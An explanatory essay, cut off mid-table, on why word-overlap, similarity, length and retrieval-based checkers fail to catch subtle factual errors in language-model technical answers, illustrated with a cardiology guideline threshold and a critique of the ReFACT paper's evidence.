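# Why surface cues and retrieval-based checking miss subtle factual errors in technical answers

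## The claim, where it comes from and how it can be tested

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer technical questions fluently even when they get a detail wrong. A subtle error is a false detail in an otherwise sound technical answer that a reader without training in the field would not notice. Most programs that look for such errors work in one of two ways. Some judge the answer by surface cues, which are properties of the text alone, such as length, vocabulary, tone or word overlap. Others, known as retrieval-based checkers, search for documents on the subject and compare the answer with what they find. In September 2025, a group of computer scientists in Potsdam wrote that neither approach catches subtle errors reliably. If they are right, much of the automatic checking now applied to technical answers is less reliable than it seems.

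An example from cardiology shows how small such an error can be. An atrial high-rate episode is a run of very fast beats in the heart's upper chambers, detected by a pacemaker or another implanted device. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline on the subject, ESC (2024), sets the minimum rate at 170 beats per minute in a footnote to a table of definitions. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had a language model answer questions about this guideline and three others, and two of its answers gave the threshold as 175. Their automatic checker accepted the figure both times. Baghirli, a practising internist, later caught the error while reading a sample of accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts.

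An episode at 172 beats per minute counts under the 2024 guideline but not under the answer, which sets the cut-off at 175. Nothing about 175 looks odd. The unit and the rest of the sentence are right, and *Atrial High-Rate Episodes and Subclinical Atrial Fibrillation*, a review article, lists other definitions that start at 180 and at 190.

### Kinds of subtle error

Technical answers can get details wrong in more ways than a shifted number. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025), the paper from Potsdam, used a model to plant errors in answers from the science forum r/AskScience by swapping a term or negating a sentence. The errors in the cardiology answers were not planted. Most are wrong numbers or recommendations of the wrong strength, and a few are recommendations applied to the wrong patients. The planted errors, the cardiology errors and the changes between guideline editions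 together give six kinds of error.

| Kind | What the answer has | What is correct | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted number | An atrial high-rate episode starts at 175 beats per minute | It starts at 170 | Masimov and colleagues |
| Swapped term | "your RNA" | "your DNA" | Wang and colleagues |
| Reversed statement | Mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration | Cellular respiration breaks glucose down | Wang and colleagues |
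| Wrong population or condition | The group for whom exercise is low-risk includes extra genotypes | The guideline has a narrower group | Masimov and colleagues |
| Overstated certainty | A Class I recommendation: the treatment "is recommended" | Class IIa: it "should be considered" | Masimov and colleagues |
| Outdated fact | Surgeons "may" consider closing the left atrial appendage, a pouch in the heart, to prevent stroke (2020) | Closure during heart surgery "is recommended", alongside anticoagulant drugs (2024) | ESC |

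Shifted numbers seem to be the most common kind of error, at least in cardiology. Of 59 distinct errors that Masimov and colleagues confirmed by hand, 25 were wrong cut-offs, doses or boundaries, and 22 misstated the strength, grade or direction of a recommendation. However, their checker had flagged all 59, so the mix could be different among errors that a checker misses.

The kinds overlap, and the running example belongs to two of them. The previous edition of the guideline, which ESC published in 2020, set the threshold at 175, so the model's figure was once correct. The model may have taken it from that edition, but this is a guess. Masimov and colleagues do describe the errors left in their answers as drift towards remembered values from older guidelines, adjacent thresholds or neighbouring patient groups. The distinction matters for checking because an outdated number is supported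 by documents written while it was current, whereas a number the model garbled will usually have no supporting document.

Errors about which patients a recommendation applies to are hard to detect for a different reason. If an answer gives a correct recommendation but omits the words that limit it to certain patients, no word in the sentence is false, and neither a reader nor a program can identify the error without knowing what is missing.

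### The sentence in ReFACT

In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues end the review of related work with one sentence claiming that errors of this sort "cannot be reliably detected through surface cues or retrieval-based methods". They cite no source for the claim, and no experiment in the paper tests it.

The group tested whether language models can spot, locate and correct the planted errors. The models saw only the question and the answer and could not search. The first version mentions FActScore, a retrieval-based scoring method, and FAVABench, a collection of texts with labelled errors, but sets both aside as incompatible. The group also did not test a range of surface cues. The closest it came was a side remark that BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, gave high scores to factually wrong corrections.

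A later version of the paper omits the sentence. That may mean little, since authors shorten reviews of related work for many reasons, and the later version keeps the milder statement that detecting such errors often takes expert knowledge. The stronger claim is plausible, but its authors did not test it, so it is still a conjecture and worth testing.

The claim also combines two claims that need separate evidence, because one could be true and the other false. The wording claim is that no property of the text alone separates answers with a subtle error from correct ones. The retrieval claim is that looking things up does not separate them either. For example, a wrong threshold of 175 might be undetectable from the wording but obvious to anyone who has the guideline.

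A model that judges an answer from memory relies on neither surface cues nor retrieval. For example, it may object to 175 because its training data contained the 2024 guideline. Most of the experiments in *ReFACT* test models that judge from memory, so even a very poor result there doesn't settle either claim.

### How a retrieval-based checker works

Most retrieval-based checkers have four steps: split, search, compare and score. The program splits the answer into atomic claims, which are short statements it can check one at a time. For each claim, it searches a collection of documents or the web and keeps the few passages closest in meaning; Masimov and colleagues kept five. A model called the verifier compares the claim with those passages and returns "supported", "refuted" or, if the passages do not settle the matter, "unverifiable". The program then turns the verdicts into a score, often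 the share of claims that are supported, or into a list of claims to rewrite. In the running example, the atomic claim would be that an atrial high-rate episode has a rate of at least 175 beats per minute. A good search would find the footnote in the 2024 guideline, which gives 170, and a good verifier would return "refuted". But the split can drop the words that tie the figure to the 2024 edition, the search can miss the footnote, and the verifier can miss the difference of five beats per minute. Even if the verdict is correct, an answer with one wrong threshold among twenty claims still scores 95 per cent.

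### True and grounded

A verifier compares a claim with a text, so it can establish at most that the claim is grounded, meaning that a cited or retrieved source supports it. A claim is true if it matches the facts, which in the running example are the contents of the 2024 guideline. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish factuality, which is agreement with the real world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with a given source whether or not that source is right.

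An answer can be grounded in a published source and still be false. *Predictive Value of Left Atrial Strain for Atrial High‐Rate Episodes in Patients* (Dell'Era, D'Amario and colleagues, 2025) attributes a threshold of more than 175 beats per minute to the 2024 guideline. A checker that retrieved that sentence would have good reason to mark an answer with the same wrong attribution as supported. *Atrial High‐Rate Episodes Mirror Atrial Fibrillation in Stroke Prediction* correctly attributes the same threshold to the 2020 guideline. Because the threshold is a convention, the error is about what a particular guideline says, and the year cited determines whether the statement is true.

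Retrieval-based checking also fails on some correct claims. The verifier labels them "unverifiable" when the collection lacks the right passage, and sometimes "refuted" when it misreads the passage it has.

### Measuring a checker

Suppose an expert reads 100 claims and finds 10 wrong. A checker flags 20 of the 100, including 8 of the 10 the expert found wrong.

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, here 8 out of 20, or 0.40. Recall is the share of wrong claims that the checker flags, here 8 out of 10, or 0.80. A user who sees only the recall would think well of this checker, but three in five of its flags are false alarms that waste the time of anyone who has to look into them.

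Plain agreement with the expert is a poor guide when errors are rare. The checker and the expert agree on 86 claims: the 8 errors that both marked and 78 correct claims that both left alone. A program that never flags anything would agree with the expert on 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

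The expert marks 10 per cent of claims as wrong and the checker flags 20 per cent, so by chance they would agree on 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.74 of the claims. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.46. This counts as moderate agreement (0.41 to 0.60) on a common scale that Masimov and colleagues also use. The program that never flags anything gets a kappa of 0.

Many detectors return a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, and the usual measure for these is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector scores a random wrong item above a random correct one, with ties counting half. Suppose two wrong claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct claims score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong claim scores higher in five of the six pairings of a wrong claim with a correct one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing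 gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Unlike AUROC, precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If the checker above has the same recall and false-alarm rate but only 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, it catches 16 of the 20 and raises about 131 false alarms. Its precision drops from 0.40 to about 0.11. A test set in which half the answers are wrong can therefore make a detector look far more useful than it would be on answers that are mostly right.

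Recall is the hardest of these to measure because somebody has to find the errors that the checker missed. Planting errors avoids this problem, since the experimenter knows where they are. To find natural errors, an expert has to read claims that the checker accepted, which is slow. The 175 were found this way.

### What would count against the claim

If two copies of an answer differ only in the threshold, 170 in one and 175 in the other, they have the same length, tone and sentence structure. A detector that relies on those cues must give both copies the same score, so its AUROC on a set of such pairs will be 0.5. The wording claim is therefore close to true by construction for these pairs.

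Answers in real use do not come in pairs, though, and those with errors might also differ from the correct ones in other ways, such as being longer or hedging more or less. The wording claim would be undermined if a detector given only the text achieved an AUROC well above 0.5 on natural answers to new but comparable questions. Planted errors are weaker evidence because the model that plants them may leave traces of its own style, and a detector could pick up those traces instead of the mistake. The instructions to the answering model also matter. Masimov and colleagues told theirs not to hedge, which removed one possible cue.

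The retrieval claim would be weakened if a checker found its own evidence and flagged most of the subtle errors that experts have confirmed, while flagging almost no correct claims. A checker that succeeded only when given the right passage would count only partly against it, because it would show that comparison works but that search is still the obstacle. The claim would gain support if errors kept getting through even when the checker had the right passage, or if better search and stronger checkers made little difference.

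How much evidence is enough depends on the words "cannot" and "reliably" in the original sentence. One checker that works well across several fields would refute "cannot", while any number of poor checkers would show only that current ones fall short. "Reliably" has no numerical threshold. A recall of 0.80 with a precision of 0.40 might suit an editor who rechecks every flagged claim, but it would be a bad basis for telling a doctor that the unflagged claims are safe.

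## What the wording of an answer reveals about its accuracy

Programs that judge an answer by its wording mostly use one of four cues: how many words it shares with a correct answer, how close it is in meaning to one, how long it is, and how confident it sounds. None reliably exposes the wrong threshold of 175 in the running example. Length does better at identifying answers that contain an error somewhere, which is the main evidence against the wording claim.

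Measures of word overlap and similarity of meaning both require a correct answer to compare against. Researchers therefore use them mainly to grade models on questions with known answers, which is easier than checking an answer nobody has verified.

### Word overlap

ROUGE is a family of scores for grading summaries. In the versions that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, ROUGE-1 is the share of words in a reference text that also occur in the answer, and ROUGE-2 is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the reference.

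Suppose the reference is "An atrial high-rate episode starts at 170 beats per minute", which has ten words, counting "high-rate" as one. The table compares three answers: an exact copy, a copy with the wrong threshold, and a correct paraphrase, "The minimum rate for these episodes is 170 beats per minute".

| Cue | Exact copy (170) | Wrong copy (175) | Correct paraphrase (170) |
|---|---|---|---|
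| ROUGE-1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-L | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Length in words | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Hedging words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong copy has nine of the ten reference words and seven of the nine word pairs. The paraphrase shares only "170 beats per minute" with the reference. Any ROUGE cut-off strict enough to reject the wrong copy would also reject the correct paraphrase. A 200-word answer that matched its reference except for this one number would have a ROUGE-1 score of 0.995.

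*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) points out that ROUGE gives every word the same weight, so high overlap elsewhere in the text can outweigh a small factual change. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) measured the effect on summaries that people had checked for errors. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.14 with the human judgements, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. FactCC, a classifier built to find contradictions between a summary and its source, had a correlation of only 0.20.

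### Similarity of meaning

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) presents a metric designed to credit paraphrases that word-overlap metrics miss. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends partly on the surrounding words. Each token in the reference is matched to the most similar token in the answer, and the average of these similarities is the recall, R. Matching in the other direction gives the precision, P, and the final score is 2PR / (P + R).

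In the running example, nine of the ten words have an almost perfect match. The best match for "170" is probably "175", which sits in the same place in the same sentence. If we suppose that the nine words match at 0.99 and the numbers at 0.80, the average is 0.97. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the same BERTScore for a real pair of sentences that differed only in whether a company's revenue had grown by 2% or 20%. BERTScore also rated a 4% increase as more similar to 40% (0.976) than to 3.56% (0.964). It matches digits as symbols and doesn't compare quantities. BERTScore has an option to give rare words extra weight, but this would help little if the vectors for the two numbers are almost the same.

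BERTScore is somewhat sensitive to numbers. Huang and colleagues made several altered copies of each sentence and tested whether the copy with the closest number scored higher than the copy with the most distant one. It did in 92 per cent of cases when they changed the numbers at random, and in 83 per cent when they applied fixed rules such as shifting a date or adding a decimal. However, a checker needs a cut-off that works across different sentences. When the researchers compared changes in two unrelated sentences, BERTScore identified the smaller change 67 per cent of the time for random changes and 48 per cent for rule-based ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model with extra training on financial text did no better.

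Zhang and colleagues reported this weakness in their own metric, BERTScore. In one of 560 translated sentences, Hungary closed its border on Tuesday night, but the reference gave the day as Monday. BERTScore ranked this translation 135th for similarity to its reference, while human judges ranked it 413th. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) also found that BERTScore did not penalise changed numbers, dates and pronouns.

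Both measures are still used on technical text. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) averages ROUGE-1, BERTScore and a third similarity score to grade corrections of medical errors. Such grading is risky when the error is a single term or number. In *ReFACT*, for example, wrong corrections had BERTScores above 0.85.

### Length and tone

A program can measure an answer's length and tone without a reference by counting its words and its hedges, such as "may" and "probably". In the table, the copies with 170 and 175 have the same number of each. Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model for a percentage.

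Tone seems more useful for detecting overstated certainty, such as "is recommended" where the guideline has "should be considered", because the wrong version sounds firmer. But a rule that flagged firm wording would also flag correct statements that a treatment is recommended, and it would miss answers that understate a recommendation.

Stated percentages are often uninformative too. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) had six models interpret chest X-rays and state their confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. Qwen2-VL stated 100 per cent confidence in 89 per cent of its responses, and about 74 per cent of those responses contained errors. A cue that has the same value for nearly every answer cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3 Flash did much better, with an average gap of 0.11 between stated confidence and accuracy, against 0.73 for Qwen2-VL. Even so, when Wang and Li added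 confidence, question type and case complexity to a predictor that used only length, its AUROC rose by just 0.015. Confident language was also unrelated to accuracy in the science paragraphs discussed under "Searching for evidence on a technical claim".

### A limit on any set of cues

The correct answer and an otherwise identical one with the wrong figure, 175, have the same length and tone. Any rule based on those cues therefore flags both or passes both, and classifies exactly one correctly. Adding more cues does not help if both answers share them.

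This argument covers every cue that ignores the number itself. It does not cover ROUGE with an exact reference, which scores the twins 1.00 and 0.90, or a rule that flags the figure "175" wherever it appears. Both depend on knowledge from outside the answer, because the reference supplies the correct threshold for ROUGE, and whoever wrote the rule already knew that 175 was wrong. A classifier that reads the full text and has learned the threshold also depends on outside knowledge, in this case from memory. The claim about wording is therefore safe for matched pairs only if "surface cue" excludes the detail in question.

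For answers that do not come in pairs, there is an exact limit on how far a rule can exploit differences between the features of wrong and correct answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the wrong answers that the rule flags and the correct answers that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. Let A be the set of feature values that the rule flags, W(A) the share of wrong answers with those values and C(A) the share of correct answers with them. Then

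balanced accuracy = (W(A) + 1 − C(A)) / 2 = (1 + W(A) − C(A)) / 2

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value that W(A) − C(A) can take for any choice of A. It follows that

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

For matched pairs, the two distributions are the same, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0 and the limit is 0.5. If wrong and correct answers never had the same features, TV would be 1 and a rule could separate them perfectly.

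Here is a small case with invented figures, in which the only feature is whether an answer is short, medium or long.

| Length | Share of wrong answers | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Long | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With separate categories like these, TV is half the sum of the differences, which is (0.30 + 0 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.30. No rule based on these categories can have a balanced accuracy above 0.65. Flagging the long answers reaches 0.65, because it catches 0.50 of the wrong answers and passes 0.80 of the correct ones. Ranking the answers by length gives an AUROC of about 0.70. But if only 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the rule flags 50 wrong answers and 180 correct ones, for a precision of 0.22.

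### Where length predicts errors

In real answers, length can predict errors about this well. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on short factual questions from three standard datasets. A larger model, GPT-4o-mini, marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference. When the prompt included five sample answers, the length of a single answer predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral.

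Much more elaborate detectors were only somewhat better than length. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, was the best for Llama at 0.78. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly, was the best for Mistral at 0.73. Several others did no better than length. Without the sample answers, the score for length dropped to 0.64 for both models.

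Part of this signal may come from refusals rather than false statements. Refusals were labeled as errors, and a refusal is usually longer than the name or date that would answer the question. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 questions in one collection. But refusals cannot explain all of the signal, because Mistral refused only 11 of 3,842 trivia questions and length still had an AUROC of 0.73 there.

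The signal was stronger in the X-ray experiment. Wang and Li gave each of the six models 856 chest X-rays with three prompts: describe the image, answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and list possible diagnoses. They compared the 15,408 outputs automatically with findings from radiologists' reports. Outputs with errors averaged 1,297 characters and error-free ones 402. Length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.78 across all models and 0.91 for the model whose errors were easiest to predict. Flagging outputs longer than 745 characters caught 69 per cent of those with errors and left 89 per cent of the error-free ones unflagged. This gives a balanced accuracy of 0.79, so TV was at least 0.58.

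These overall figures combine different types of question. The diagnosis prompt produced long outputs that almost always contained an error, while the yes-or-no prompt produced short outputs with far fewer errors. Length is therefore partly a sign of which prompt the model received. Within a single type of prompt, the AUROC was 0.79 for diagnoses, 0.65 for open descriptions and 0.45 for yes-or-no questions, which is slightly worse than guessing.

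Even after these corrections, length predicts some errors in natural answers better than chance. This is evidence against the strictest form of the wording claim, that nothing in the text separates good answers from bad. It is weaker evidence against the claim about subtle errors, because most mistakes in the X-ray outputs were invented or missing findings, and a wrong answer to a trivia question is usually entirely wrong. Neither experiment measured how well length predicts an error as small as a shifted threshold.

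### Why a cue can find the answer but not the error

Longer answers contain more statements that could be false. Suppose each statement has a 5 per cent chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with five statements then has a 23 per cent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95⁵), and an answer with twenty has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). Length would therefore help predict which answers contain errors, even though the statements in long answers would be just as accurate as those in short ones.

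A warning based on length would not show which statement was false, so a reader warned about a twenty-statement answer would have to check all twenty, of which about one is wrong. Changing 175 to 170 would not lower the warning either, because the answer would stay the same length. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of how researchers test error detectors, similarly notes that any score for a whole response shows neither where the error is nor how much of the response it affects.

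*The Illusion of Progress* suggests another reason for the link with length. A model that has made one mistake may add explanations to keep the answer coherent, and these may contain new mistakes. Long answers would then also be less accurate per statement, but the experiments did not test whether this happens.

A length cue can still be useful for deciding which answers an expert should read first. It cannot replace the reading.

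### How test sets inflate the scores

Some published detectors score much higher than length does, but part of their apparent success comes from how researchers label or build the test data.

One problem is the use of ROUGE to decide which answers are wrong. A common rule, which *The Illusion of Progress* examined, marks an answer as wrong if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. The score is an F1, which combines precision and recall in the same way as BERTScore. For a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference was "1813" and the model answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". Only one of the answer's twelve words is in the reference, so it scores 0.15 and the rule marks a correct answer as wrong. For a question about the number of episodes in a television season, the reference was "24 episodes" and the model answered "23 episodes",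 which is wrong but scores 0.50 and passes.

The ROUGE rule penalises long answers, so it rewards any detector that is sensitive to length. On one collection, perplexity detected Mistral's errors with an AUROC of 0.85 using ROUGE's labels but 0.58 using GPT-4o-mini's. In a human check of 200 answers, only 40 per cent of those that ROUGE marked as wrong were wrong. That figure probably understates ROUGE's accuracy, since the sample focused on answers where ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed. Across all the answers, ROUGE predicted GPT-4o-mini's labels fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral when the prompt had no sample answers. BERTScore was weaker, at 0.77 and 0.73. Word overlap works on short answers because a wrong name or date often shares no word with the right one, but in a long technical answer with one wrong detail, nearly all the words still match.

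A second problem is that false answers in a test set may be worded differently from the true ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detectors on six collections. Most detectors analyse a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, so in principle they could find errors that the wording does not reveal. In four of the collections, however, the prompt contains both a correct and a false answer. As a control, the researchers built a baseline that measures only how similar the answers are in vocabulary. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval (whose answer pairs came from ChatGPT), 0.89 on legal questions and 0.71 on medical ones.

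When they repeated the HaluEval test with answers that the model wrote freely, the score of their own detector, DRIFT, fell from 0.96 to 0.62. On RAGTruth, a collection of freely written answers based on supplied documents, almost every detector scored close to 0.5. The exception was HaluBench, another collection of freely written answers, where DRIFT and an older detector, SAPLMA, both reached 0.91. It is hard to tell how much of that success comes from wording, because the paper reports the vocabulary baseline on HaluBench as about 0.50 in one place and 0.77 in another.

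The 0.98 on HaluEval is therefore weak evidence against the wording claim, because a model wrote the false answers there on purpose. Belikova and Rykov argue more generally that success on artificial test sets does not necessarily carry over to errors that models make on their own.

Surface cues can also distort the results of checkers that compare a text with its source. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small classifier to predict from features such as word overlap whether people had judged a summary accurate. They used its results to sort other summaries into easy, medium and hard groups. All six checkers did worse on the hard summaries, where the classifier had been confidently wrong. Labelling mistakes may explain some of that drop, because mislabelled summaries are likely to end up in the hard group.

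In their second, more direct experiment, they took summaries with errors and appended random sentences from the source document, which were true but did not correct the errors. For most checkers, this raised the score about as much as correcting the errors did, or more. GPT-4o-mini, which they simply asked for a rating, was largely unaffected.

### Answers with a growing number of errors

A good accuracy score should fall as an answer accumulates errors. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested this with 100 questions that people had typed into Google and answers drawn mostly from Wikipedia. A language model paraphrased each answer, then corrupted it in four steps, each adding new errors to the earlier ones. In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence changes from July 4, 1776 to August 5, 1776, then to August 5, 1781, and the last version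 also places the colonies under Spanish rule. This answer's length and tone hardly change, so neither would reveal the loss of accuracy.

All the scoring methods in the experiment could compare the answer being scored with the correct one. Some split both texts into claims and compared these one by one, while others asked a single model for an overall judgement. The table shows how closely the scores followed the number of corruption steps. A Kendall correlation of −1 would mean that the score fell with every added step, and a Pearson correlation of −1 would mean that it fell by the same amount each time.

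| Method | Pearson correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing claims one by one | −0.82 to −0.87 | −0.94 to −0.96 |
| One overall judgement | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |

Gharsallah and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of the same kind, GO FIGURE, in which ROUGE sometimes gave more corrupted summaries higher scores, but they did not run ROUGE or BERTScore themselves. The methods that did well in their own test compare the content of the claims with a correct answer, so the success of those methods is not evidence that wording alone reveals errors.

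A method can also have a high correlation across the five versions and still miss the smallest error. Suppose it scores them 1.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Its Pearson correlation with the number of corruption steps is −0.97, better than any method in the table, but it misses the first step. In the Independence Day answer, that step changes a single date, so the version it produces is the closest to a subtle error.

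## Models judging answers without looking anything up

*ReFACT* tested models that judged answers from memory alone. They scored poorly, but they are now old, and the paper's table does not fully support some of its conclusions.

### How the errors got into the answers

Wang and colleagues took their material from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated forum. They kept questions with a vote score of at least 4, paired each with its top-rated answer, and dropped pairs shorter than 500 characters or longer than 1,000. This left 10,282 pairs.

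The model Gemma-2-27B then corrupted the answers in one of two ways. For a negation, it reversed the meaning of each factual sentence in turn and kept the most convincing false version. For a replacement, it chose a key phrase, preferably a technical term that few laypeople would know, and replaced it with a wrong term throughout the answer. A second program filtered out replacements that meant the same as the original.

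Some of the sample replacements in the instructions to Gemma are invented terms. "Mirror neurons" becomes "echo neurons", and "driplines", the boundaries between nuclei that hold together and nuclei that don't, becomes "stabilitylines". If many of the planted errors are like these, they differ from errors such as a wrong threshold, which looks the same as a correct one.

Three people checked each corrupted answer, and the researchers kept it if at least two found it coherent, relevant and false. In a batch of 400, about 58 per cent passed. The finished collection has 1,001 answers, 527 with a negation and 474 with a replaced term.

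On a sample of 100 answers, pairs of annotators gave the same verdict only 73 per cent of the time. If each annotator accepted 58 per cent of the answers, they would agree on 51 per cent by chance, so Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.44. The two-out-of-three rule removes some doubtful cases, but probably not all. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the original answers may also contain mistakes, and a model that objects to one of these mistakes loses a point.

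### The three tasks

In the first task, the model gets a question with one answer and judges whether any part of the answer is false. It judges the original and the corrupted version separately, so half the answers are wrong and guessing scores 0.50. In another form of this task, it gets both versions side by side, in random order, and has to identify the corrupted one.

In the second task, the model is told that the answer contains an error and must locate it by returning the false sentence or term. The reply counts as correct if its overlap with the marked error makes up at least half of the text covered by the two together, counting shared text once.

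The third task, correction, uses only replaced terms. The instructions describe an answer with the false term blanked out, and the model must fill the gap with the original's exact words. A correct synonym counts as wrong, so the scores probably understate what the models know. The table gives each model's accuracy. The number in most model names is the size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

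| Model | Judge one answer | Compare two answers | Locate a negation | Locate a replaced term | Correct the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
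| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

GPT-4o, with an accuracy of 0.67, flagged 66 per cent of the corrupted answers but also about a third of the originals. At these rates, if only one answer in ten were wrong, fewer than one in five of its flags would be right. Llama-3.3-70B had the same accuracy, but it caught 90 per cent of the corrupted answers and flagged more than half of the originals.

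### Where the models looked for the error

The models made 5,826 wrong guesses when trying to locate a replaced term. Wang and colleagues classed 61 per cent of these guesses as unrelated in meaning to the real error, and 91 per cent shared no characters with it. They conclude that the models pick "salient distractors", terms that stand out in the text, instead of working out which statement is false.

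Their breakdown only partly supports this explanation. Technical terms make up 12.5 per cent of the wrong guesses and named entities, such as people and places, 8.8 per cent. The largest group, at 35.1 per cent, is general content, which need not stand out. The breakdown also lacks a comparison with random guessing. The answers typically have 130 words or more and the replaced term only a few, so a model that picked phrases at random would also mostly pick unrelated text. To show that prominence matters, the researchers would need to compare how often models choose prominent terms with how often such terms occur in the answers.

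Wang and colleagues also stress that the pattern persists at every model size. They report that the unrelated share falls only from 67 per cent for a 1B model to 61 per cent for a 70B one, but this compares a Gemma model with a Llama model. Within the Gemma family, their published figures add up to a fall from 67 per cent at 1B to 52 per cent at 27B. Among the Llama models, the share falls from 64 to 61 per cent.

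Accuracy improves much more with size. Between the smallest and largest Gemma models, it rises from 0.51 to 0.71 for judging one answer and from 0.10 to 0.46 for locating a replaced term. But size alone does not solve the problem. Gemma-3-27B was no better than Gemma-3-12B at locating replaced terms, and Llama-3.3-70B scored only 0.13 on that task.

### Comparing two answers

Most of the models did worse when they saw the correct and the corrupted answer together. This is surprising, because the two differ only in the error. In Wang and colleagues' example, GPT-4o's F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.67 to 0.53, and its accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.60.

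The two F1 scores do not seem to measure the same thing. If a model chooses between two options, the F1 for at least one of them must be at least as high as the accuracy. For the side-by-side task, the paper reports an F1 of 0.53 for GPT-4o on both original and corrupted answers, below its accuracy of 0.60. For Gemma-3-12B, it reports 0.48 on both, with an accuracy of 0.71. The scores would make sense as averages over the possible replies, sometimes including a third reply that never counts as correct. Two-thirds of Gemma's 0.71 accuracy, for example, is 0.47, close to its reported F1.

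The loss of accuracy is still real. A model could judge the two answers separately, choose the one it accepts, and pick at random when it accepts or rejects both. On average, this would be as accurate as judging single answers. GPT-4o did worse than that, as did Gemma-3-27B (0.56 instead of 0.71) and Llama-3.3-70B (0.50 instead of 0.67). Llama may have nearly always picked the answer in the same position, which would explain both its chance-level accuracy and its low average F1. Gemma-3-12B, however, improved from 0.65 to 0.71, so comparing answers isn't always harder.

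Other figures in the text contradict the table. For accuracy in correcting terms, the text gives 0.44 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.23 for Llama-3.3-70B, but the table gives 0.24 and 0.16. In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o's accuracy as 0.47 in the text and 0.28 in the table, but the text of the later version agrees with the table.

### Newer models

There seem to be no published *ReFACT* scores for models newer than the Gemma 3 family, which came out in 2025. The closest test of later models, *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders et al., January 2026), is about false statements in questions. It put 400 questions about health, finance and law to six models, including GPT-5. Each question opened with a confident falsehood, phrased like "As we know...", and another model judged whether the reply would make the reader realise the statement was false.

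With meaningless replies excluded, an 80B version of the open model Qwen3 had the best average accuracy, at 94.7 per cent. This suggests that newer models detect false statements far more often than the *ReFACT* scores imply. But every question contained a falsehood, so a model that flagged everything would have had a perfect score. The falsehood was also in a prominent place, while in *ReFACT* it could be anywhere in a long answer.

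A test from July 2026 is less encouraging. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions. Each question gives a description that broadly fits two similar scientists, plus one fact that rules out one of them. To illustrate, they describe a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and ask whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may pick Einstein because his name so often appears with relativity. To see whether the model knew the deciding fact, they also asked about it directly, in a separate question for each scientist.

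| Model | Effort spent on reasoning | Wrong choices | Share of wrong choices where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | low | 37.2% | 55% |
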